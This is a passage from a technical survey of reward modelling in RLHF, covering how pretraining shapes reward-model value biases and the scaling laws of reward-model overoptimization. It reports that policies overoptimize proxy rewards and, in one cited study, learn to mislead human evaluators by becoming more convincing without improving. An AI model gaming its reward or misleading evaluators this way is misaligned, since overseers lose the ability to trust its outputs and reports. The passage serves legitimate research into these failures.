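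A weaker claim may be enough in practice. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that the biases of neural networks match it well. No learner can do better than chance on average over all possible targets, so any success depends on such a match. Networks' success on images and text is good evidence of a match in those fields. There is much less evidence for human objectives, because a reward function is harder for people to check than a label.

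Even when the true objective is fairly simple, a still simpler one may also fit the comparisons. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to difficult problems probably rely on superficial features and will fail outside the training conditions. In a reward model, answer length is an obvious candidate for such a feature. A universal prior would favour the same shortcut at first, but it would also give the true objective enough weight to guarantee that it overtakes the shortcut after a limited number of comparisons on which the two clearly disagree. A network's prior guarantees no such limit.

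## What pretraining adds to the prior

How simple a reward function is for a network depends on the features the network already computes. A network with random weights would have to learn what makes an answer polite from comparisons alone, so it would more easily learn a shortcut such as answer length. A pretrained language model probably represents politeness already, because politeness helps predict how a conversation continues. Developers start reward models from such language models, so the prior over rewards depends on the pretraining text as well as the architecture.

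Suppose that developers train only the head of the reward model on one comparison. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the reward of any other response z by

Δr(z) = η · (1 − p) · (e(y⁺) − e(y⁻)) · e(z),

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the person's choice. The inner product depends entirely on the pretrained features. Say that a person prefers a kind answer to a curt one, and z is an answer in praise of friendship. If the inner product is 0.8 with one language model's features and 0.1 with another's, the same comparison raises the reward of z eight times as much in the first case. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, analyse this kind of training and find that the rewards change mainly according to the similarity of the responses' hidden representations.

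Developers usually train the whole network, including the features, but they take small steps and go through the data only once or twice. The result resembles a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights, under which a reward function is less probable the further the weights must move to produce it, though nobody writes such a prior down. The head's starting weights matter less. By the maximum-margin result, sufficiently long training removes their influence if some head ranks every pair correctly, but the features still determine which head has the largest margin.

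### One-word answers from ten reward models

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Six were built on versions of Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. The prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and each model scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. The Llama vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and the Gemma vocabulary about 256,000.

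Two of the models were trained by the same developer on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words like "love". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, but "LOVE" was close behind at 3.25, and scores went as low as about −11.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how similarly each pair of ten reward models ranked the tokens. Base model, developer, size and RewardBench rank each predicted this similarity when tested alone. In a joint regression, RewardBench rank had nearly all the explanatory power, and the base model's contribution was no longer significant at the 5% level. Ten models give only 45 pairs, and three of the four Gemma models were close together near the top of the leaderboard, so it is hard to separate the influence of base model from that of RewardBench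 rank with these data. The paper reports that the base model accounts for 27% of the variance in token-rank differences, but that figure includes any variance it shares with the other factors.

The 2026 study tested the difference more systematically, with 54 prompts and ten leading reward models, again six based on Llama and four on Gemma. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in varied wording. Scoring whole vocabularies on every prompt would have taken too much computation, so Christian and colleagues scored words from lists that psychologists use to measure values in text. One list covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

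When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). For normal distributions with equal spread, a difference of 0.4 means that a random result from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

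On average, the highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words for both Gemma-based and Llama-based models, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. In a search of the tokens that both vocabularies contain, the top 10 for Gemma-based models included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33.

A second list covered five moral concepts. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models to words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. A model that ranks authority words high for both questions may favour those words regardless of what they mean. The 2025 study is consistent with this, since most of its reward models gave higher scores to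 more common words, even as answers to the question about the worst thing. The result for agency and communion did reverse, which makes it more convincing than most of the others.

### The reward implied by two language models

If the difference comes from pretraining, it should also appear in the language models themselves. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns when given the same prompts. For prompts about the best thing, Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing. They found this both before and after the models were tuned to follow instructions, which traces the difference to pretraining.

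They also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward function. The best policy under a KL penalty is π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β), and solving for the reward gives

R(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + c,

where c depends only on the prompt. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out, such a constant does not affect the optimal policy. The formula works for any two language models that give every token some probability, even if nobody derived one from the other. With Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

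The raw log-ratio poorly reflects how the models differ in practice, because it can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the average of the two models' probabilities. The table below uses invented probabilities, with β = 1 and c = 0.

| Token | Probability, Gemma | Probability, Llama | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
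| A stray code fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.000007 |
| "Freedom" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| "Love" | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.1 | −0.44 |

The weighted score shows where the two models' behaviour differs most, though it is no longer the reward that would turn one into the other. To check this, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to answer the prompts about the best thing with one of ten words related to authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they formatted the prompts as in training, the weighted score put all ten words in its top ten, but the raw log-ratio did not.

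With the real models and the prompt about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. Single tokens are hard to interpret, though. The tokens that most favoured Llama also included "Friend" and "Har", which could begin "Friendship" and "Harmony", both communion words.

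The base model can influence the final policy twice, through the reward model and through the KL penalty. Suppose the starting policy makes "freedom" four times as probable as "love", and a reward model built on the same base scores "freedom" 1 unit higher. With β = 1, the optimal policy makes "freedom" about 11 times as probable as "love".

A reward model can also use the log-ratio β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward, without a separate head. Developers train the language model π so that this reward predicts people's choices, and π₀ is the model before this training. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same six language models. The log-ratio models were usually less accurate when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues explain that log-ratio rewards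 depend more on the exact tokens, so raising the reward of one answer may not raise the reward of another answer with the same meaning. How developers compute the reward from a pretrained network is therefore also part of the prior.

### Training on identical data

The ten open reward models differed in their training as well as their base. To isolate the effect of the base, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same data, the same settings and the usual Bradley–Terry loss for both, and trained them with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. They drew about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, Skywork, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 from another, Unified Feedback.

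During training on Skywork, the Gemma-based and Llama-based models differed most in how they ranked agency and communion words at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. The gap narrowed until about step 4,000, then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. It narrowed because the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

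Runs with more data ended with smaller gaps, and about 100,000 comparisons largely closed the gap between Llama and Gemma. The source of the data made little difference. In a further experiment, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the other two remained after more than 100,000 comparisons and seemed to widen in the Skywork run.

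Of the reward models compared, those with the most training data came from other researchers, who had used more than 630,000 comparisons. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was still large. However, their developers had kept the language model's original output layer and added a regularizer that preserves its ability to generate text. Such a regularizer could also preserve the base model's values, so these models do not show that 630,000 comparisons are too few under ordinary training.

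No independent replication of the result for agency and communion seems to have appeared by October 2026. Related work on language models is mixed. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, also found large shifts early in training, and a more lasting influence from the base model and its pretraining data than from the feedback dataset or training method. But *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that the values of Olmo-3, an open language model, changed considerably during fine-tuning, with safety-related values rising when it was trained on example answers and falling when it was then trained on preferences.

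### Why the starting point still matters

A gap can last even if the prior is weak. Comparisons between chatbot answers seldom require a choice between love and freedom, so even many of them may leave the prior odds almost unchanged. The loss function may also contribute to the plateau within a run. The training signal from a pair is 1 − p, which is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal but only 0.018 once the preferred answer is ahead by 4. After the model has fitted most pairs, little signal remains to change anything else.

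A reward model's values can change quickly when new comparisons directly address them. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took two strong reward models already trained on 26 million comparisons and trained each on 1,000 more, in which the preferred answer gave harmful advice about either medicine or money. Before this, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful answer higher in a test covering eight areas of advice. In the seven areas outside its new training data, it did so in 86% of pairs after the medical training and 97% after the financial training.

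The model's score on a standard benchmark fell by only about five points, so it had not simply lost its ability to judge answers. In a control that rewarded politeness instead, the model scored the harmful answer higher in fewer than 10% of pairs. The reversal was much weaker on open-ended questions, where the model scored harmful answers higher in 17% and 37% of pairs.

These results are compatible with a strong influence of the starting features. Harmful medical advice can only affect scores for legal or career advice if the network represents them similarly. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* by training language models on one value at a time and measuring the effect on others. The similarity of two values in the base model's activations predicted how much training on one would affect the other, with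 a rank correlation of 0.45. The similarity of their written descriptions gave a correlation of only 0.05, and the best possible score for a measure of this kind was about 0.89. Similarity in activations therefore partly predicts how training on one value affects others, but leaves much of the effect unexplained.

Liu and colleagues also found that the relations between values were similar in Olmo and Qwen models, with an average correlation of 0.84. The relations between values can therefore be similar across language models even when the models' preferences among those values differ.

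The experiments by Christian and colleagues show that the learned reward depends on the starting point, but they don't show which starting point is wrong. Agency and communion are both human values, and people disagree about the greatest thing in the world. If there is one correct ranking, two models that rank the words differently can't both be right, so at least one contains an error that its training did not remove. If people's rankings differ, each model's ranking may be close to that of different people. Deciding between the models would require human judgements on the same questions.

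One-word answers are also far from the responses in ordinary preference data, so they are useful for detecting the prior's effect but a poor basis for estimating its size in normal use. Christian and colleagues note that searches for the highest-scoring longer answers in the 2025 study gave the same qualitative patterns. They expect the differences to appear in language models trained against these rewards, but did not train any to test this.

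### Human concepts as a head start

Pretraining may also bring the prior closer to what people want. In the earlier example with two candidate reward functions, the one with a prior weight of 2^(−100) became more probable than the other after 59 choices of the short answer. If pretraining raises that weight to 2^(−10), six choices are enough. A universal learner could benefit in the same way, because the program for a person's reward function may be much shorter if it can refer to a large body of human text.

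There is some evidence that language models contain such knowledge. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four pretrained models on moral judgements without giving them human labels. They searched for a set of labels that contains no contradictions and in which the model can predict each label from the others. On about 2,000 everyday statements, such as one about whether quitting a job without notice is polite, each model's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time. One of the models had done barely better than chance when asked directly.

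The results were weakest on judging which of two events is more pleasant, the task that most resembles a reward comparison. Two smaller models reached only 60% on this task, and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 82%. The datasets were also public, so the pretraining data may have included some of the answers.

Human-like representations seem to help in learning values. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn and Sucholutsky, 2023), learners chose among described actions whose rewards came from human judgements. Learners generalized better and explored more safely when they judged similarity between actions more as people do. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong results for images and text from a linear head on frozen pretrained features, which is the restrictive Gaussian process described earlier. The training comparisons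 determined which information the head extracted, and higher accuracy on preferences did not always improve best-of-n selection.

However, good features for human concepts need not make human preferences easy to extract. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of one language model to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. It was right for about 61% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and a non-linear classifier reached about 65%. The first version of the paper had reported 84.5% for the linear classifier and 95.2% for the non-linear one.

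The weights of all reward functions must sum to one, so whatever weight pretraining adds to some, it takes from others. No known result limits how much weight a particular reward function can lose. Reward models built on the same pretrained model also share much of this prior, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. This is one reason to build ensembles from language models with different pretraining seeds.

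## Measurements of reward-model overoptimization

Measuring overoptimization requires reliable scores for the policy throughout optimization, and collecting that many human judgements is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, then optimized against the proxies' scores. Because the gold model could score responses without human judges, they could track both the proxy and gold rewards during optimization.

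### A large model in place of people

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers then shifted all rewards so that the starting policy's average was 0, and scaled the gold reward to have a variance of 1.

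*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the true "human" reward model generally lies outside the class that a developer's reward model can represent. The gold model was made much larger than the proxies to create a similar mismatch. However, the gold model and the proxies all belonged to the GPT-3 family, so they probably shared many features from pretraining. People's preferences may be harder for a proxy to learn than those of a larger model from the same family.

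### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. They found that two formulas describe the gold reward well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In both, α sets the initial gain and β determines how quickly further optimization reduces it. Their values depend on the proxy and the optimization method. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

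For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25.

| Responses per prompt, n | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The decline is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If β were 0.1, the peak would be at d = 5, and reaching it would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Best-of-n with a good proxy may therefore never reach its peak in practice.

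For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is α − β ln d − β, so the reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a value of β · exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at d = 2.72. Because β appears in an exponent, small reductions in β matter more than for best-of-n. Halving β to 0.25 moves the peak to d = 20 and raises it to 5.0, whereas halving it for best-of-n only doubles the peak. The formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives without this defect, but those fit the data worse, extrapolated worse, or needed another free parameter.

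Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. However, the test extended the range of d only from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement-learning formula had no equivalent test, because they had seen the whole curves before choosing it. They also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, so a developer who sees only proxy scores can't use these formulas to locate the peak in gold reward.

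KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. In these experiments, reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence for the same effect, about ten times as large according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*. Best-of-n only selects among the starting policy's responses, while every step of reinforcement learning changes the policy further. Some of those changes increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

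### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

With 90,000 training comparisons, larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and had lower β. The coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α was enough for all proxy sizes, so in the formula a larger proxy increases the gold reward only by delaying its decline.

More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. Below that number, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance, and optimizing them gained little. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. The average loss across proxy sizes was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

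Larger pretrained networks did not need many fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, though they improved faster afterwards. One might expect a bigger difference at the threshold if larger networks simply start with a better prior. Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be specific to their setup.

Gao and colleagues found that the size of the policy mattered less than they had expected. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against a proxy with 12 million. The larger policy started better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. A second proxy, with 3 billion parameters, gave similar results. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and they add that none of their models was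 capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

Gao and colleagues found that varying the strength of the KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They suspect that the result is sensitive to the training settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence but may need more training steps to get there.

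If a penalty works only like early stopping, it can prevent a decline but cannot raise the peak. Choosing its strength also requires knowing roughly where the peak is, which cannot be read from the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues can locate the peak with their gold model, but a developer who relies on human labels has to pay for new judgements.

Developers can also train on new judgements by collecting fresh comparisons on the current policy's responses, retraining the proxy and continuing optimization. If the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances d add up, splitting a given distance into k rounds raises the final gold reward by β · d · ln k. In the example with β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would add 1.9 to a reward of 1.36. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k because ln k has no upper limit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation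 in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds experimentally, again with labels from a model, which has 7 billion parameters.

### Without a separate reward model

Some methods use the log-ratio β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward. They have no separate proxy to exploit, so it is less obvious that overoptimization should occur. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the Bradley–Terry loss, IPO penalizes the squared distance between the reward difference and a fixed target, and SLiC stops increasing the difference once it is large enough.

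They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β to obtain different KL divergences. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. With all three methods, this win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models with a loose KL constraint often performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. IPO was the least prone to overoptimization, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

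The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to deteriorate almost immediately. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size because here one network is both policy and reward model. A larger policy therefore comes with a larger reward model, which also helped in the earlier experiments.

The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well when win rates replaced gold rewards, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. But a quadratic function of d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a peaked function of d, but they don't show which of these two is right.

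To see what the models had learned to reward, Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the log-ratio a linear function of response length could explain on new prompts. Length explained much more in the smallest model than in the two larger ones, and more when the KL constraint was tight. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL constraint relies more on simple features. A strong bias towards simple functions would produce the same reliance on length. Adding a correction for length to the training objective did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

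The comparisons left much of the reward undetermined. Suppose a dataset contains only two judgements, one preferring response A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when the two log-ratios are equal. If the starting policy gives A and B the same probability, a policy that chooses each half the time minimizes the loss. So does one that gives A and B the same tiny probability and nearly always produces a third response, C, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved probability to responses outside the data. How the probability of such responses changes depends on the network and its training.

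With DPO and SLiC, how accurately the log-ratio predicted preferences had little or no relation to the win rate. With IPO, the two were related only because larger models did better on both.

### How much reward the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that the effect of the amount of data on α and β was less regular than that of proxy size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address this question in the most recent account, from September 2026. They conclude that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

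√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence that the policy may have from its starting point. Whichever of log M and K is smaller limits the gain.

Their theory describes a simple selection problem. Each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with mean μ and variance σ². A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The starting policy chooses among the admissible responses without knowing anything about their rewards, so its average reward is μ. An informed policy sees the comparisons before choosing. Its expected gain over μ can be at most

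σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The proof limits the gain in two ways. A standard inequality relates the averages of any quantity under two distributions to their KL divergence. Applied to the two policies, it says that for every t > 0,

t · gain ≤ K + ln E₀[exp(t(R − μ))],

where E₀ is the average under the starting policy. For Gaussian rewards the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2, and the right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is the limit from the KL budget.

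The limit from the data follows from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. Every other response still has an expected reward of μ. The policy can therefore at best pick the highest of about 2pM Gaussian draws or fall back on an average response. The expected maximum exceeds μ by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Within this model, no training method can exceed this limit, because the argument doesn't depend on how the proxy is fitted.

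A suitable choice of comparisons brings the gain within a factor of √2 of the upper bound when both the data and the KL budget are very large. With M comparisons, one can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, or about 775 responses for 300,000 comparisons. The results rank these responses, and the policy picks the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that noisy Bradley–Terry answers give the same asymptotic result.

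In practice, the KL budget should grow with log M. Multiplying the data by 500 raises ln M by 6.2. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, that would justify up to 500 times as many responses per prompt. However, the theorem does not explain why the gold reward falls after its peak. Its upper bound stays constant once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), and the proxy in its construction is a correct posterior mean, so optimizing it harder never lowers the gold reward on average.

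The assumption that rewards are independent is also strong. Under it, a comparison provides information only about the two responses compared, whereas a GP's kernel or a network's features carry that information to other responses. The limit from the data depends on this assumption, because M comparisons can inform the learner about far more than 2M responses if the responses share features. The limit from the KL budget holds without it. Aouad and colleagues intend p to represent how well the data generalize across prompts, but they do not derive it from any property of a reward model.

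### Testing the square-root-logarithmic law

Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. The proxies started from a different family, Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers formed 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

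They then evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They optimized either by best-of-n or by reweighting the responses in proportion to exp(R/β), which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward across all tested amounts of optimization. In some runs, they sampled each label from the Bradley–Terry model, which made about a third of the labels differ from the noiseless ones.

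The next table shows R², the share of variation in peak gold reward that each formula explains, for four of the ten settings. Aouad and colleagues fitted each formula to ten proxies, with two free parameters, an intercept and a slope.

| Proxy and labels | Optimization | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
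| 1.7B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. With the smallest proxy, statistical tests could not distinguish the two, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The tests favoured √log M for both larger proxies with noiseless labels. With noisy labels, R² for √log M fell to between 0.947 and 0.963. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels mean more data are needed before the predicted pattern appears.

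The two fits are similar because ln M is nearly a linear function of its square root over this range. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ln M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.53 to 3.55, and a straight line relating the two is never off by more than about 4% of the range. A larger range would separate the formulas better. With another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, the log M formula predicts the same additional gain as before, and the √log M formula predicts about 77% as much.

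Both formulas imply diminishing returns from more data. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons multiplies √log M by only about 1.4. The measured gain need not rise by the same factor, because the fits include an intercept. Still, a developer who tries to correct a reward model's errors by collecting more comparisons of the same kind should expect slow progress.

The experiment also departs from the theory because its evaluation prompts were new, so the training comparisons had not covered the responses to them. If a comparison were informative only about the two responses in it, the proxies would have gained nothing on these prompts. All of the measured gain therefore came from generalization, which depended on the features and training of the Qwen3 models. The law may describe this generalization well, but the proof does not explain why.

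### What model labels leave out

All these experiments measure the loss from optimizing a proxy instead of the gold model. They don't measure the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want, and Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their work. One of their examples shows the gap. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a proxy picked the right answer, "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an explanation of potholes, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than that of the right answer.

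Label noise brings the simulation somewhat closer to human data. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites work by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Best-of-n then became worse beyond n = 16. But random errors differ from errors that people share, such as a preference for confident-sounding answers. That preference would point in the same direction in every comparison, so a reward model would learn it more accurately from more data.

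Another approach is to train both models on human data. The textbook describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against the first model and scored it with the second. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements in the first model's score no longer carried over to the second's. This shows overoptimization with human labels, but the method would not detect errors present in both halves of the data.

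The judgements of learned reward models also differ from people's fairly often. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared its reward models with human judgements on a private set of preferences. Agreement ranged from 71.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 81.2% for an 8-billion-parameter one. A reward model of this quality can serve as a gold standard for studying the shape of overoptimization curves, but its score may peak at a different point from human approval.

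Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used preferences inferred from Reddit votes on stories. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It labelled data for smaller judges, which then compared a policy's stories during training. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

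The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of story pairs. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold-model rating. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the gold-model rating of the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. The rating of the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

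Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well. The new result from Raychev and colleagues suggests that this does not hold across different kinds of reward model. They stress that their ranking depends on the learned gold model and does not measure human judgement. A limited follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive.

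Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem of labels. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measured best-of-n by whether the chosen answer was correct. On public data covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code, they found few declines, all in code generation. These data had only 32 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.5. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, so a test of this size would not have detected it.

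In a separate test with up to 256 answers per mathematics problem, no reward model given both question and answer showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy. When one of the models was given only the answers, its accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and was 6 percentage points lower at best-of-256. Overoptimization is therefore not inevitable at ordinary sample counts, though correctness is an easier target than human preference because it doesn't vary from person to person.

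Direct human checks are rare and small. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), non-expert annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. Comparing only these two policies shows that optimization helped up to that point, but not whether stopping earlier or continuing would have been better. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have traced the whole curve of human preference against KL divergence by collecting new human judgements at each level.

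Even that experiment would need careful judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that, on a question-answering task, human evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after reinforcement learning against a reward model trained for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general reward model. The policies had become more convincing without becoming better at the task. Human approval could therefore keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, so a curve based on quick human judgements could put the peak too late or miss it.

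## What overoptimization implies about the prior

A falling gold reward shows that something is wrong with the proxy, but the fault need not lie in its prior. In an appendix, Aouad and colleagues use an identity to show which proxies could never cause such a fall on average. Suppose the prior and the observation model are right, and the proxy is the exact posterior mean, r̂(i) = E[Rᵢ | T], where Rᵢ is the true reward of response i and T is the set of comparisons. Then any policy that chooses responses using only the data earns, on average, the reward the proxy predicts.

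To derive this, let π(i | T, A) be the probability that the policy picks response i, given the data and the prompt A, and let J be the response it picks. Then

E[R_J] = E[Σᵢ π(i | T, A) · E[Rᵢ | T, A]] = E[Σᵢ π(i | T, A) · r̂(i)] = E[r̂(J)].

The first step holds because the policy has no information about the rewards beyond T and A, so its choice of a response is no further evidence about that response's reward. The second step assumes that the prompt is independent of the rewards and the data. Neither step depends on the strength of the optimization, so even if a system keeps the best of a million responses, the prediction for the chosen one is still right on average. Loosening the KL constraint only adds policies to choose from, so the highest achievable proxy reward cannot fall, and neither can the average gold reward, which is equal to it.

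The identity averages over reward functions drawn from the prior, so it need not hold for any particular person. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the person's true reward function have prior weight w. Overestimates for this function can balance underestimates for the others, so the identity only bounds the function's expected overestimate by (1 − w)/w. This bound is informative only if w is above one half. Under a universal prior, a reward function with a 1,000-bit program has a weight of about 2^(−1000), which is far too small for the bound to be informative.

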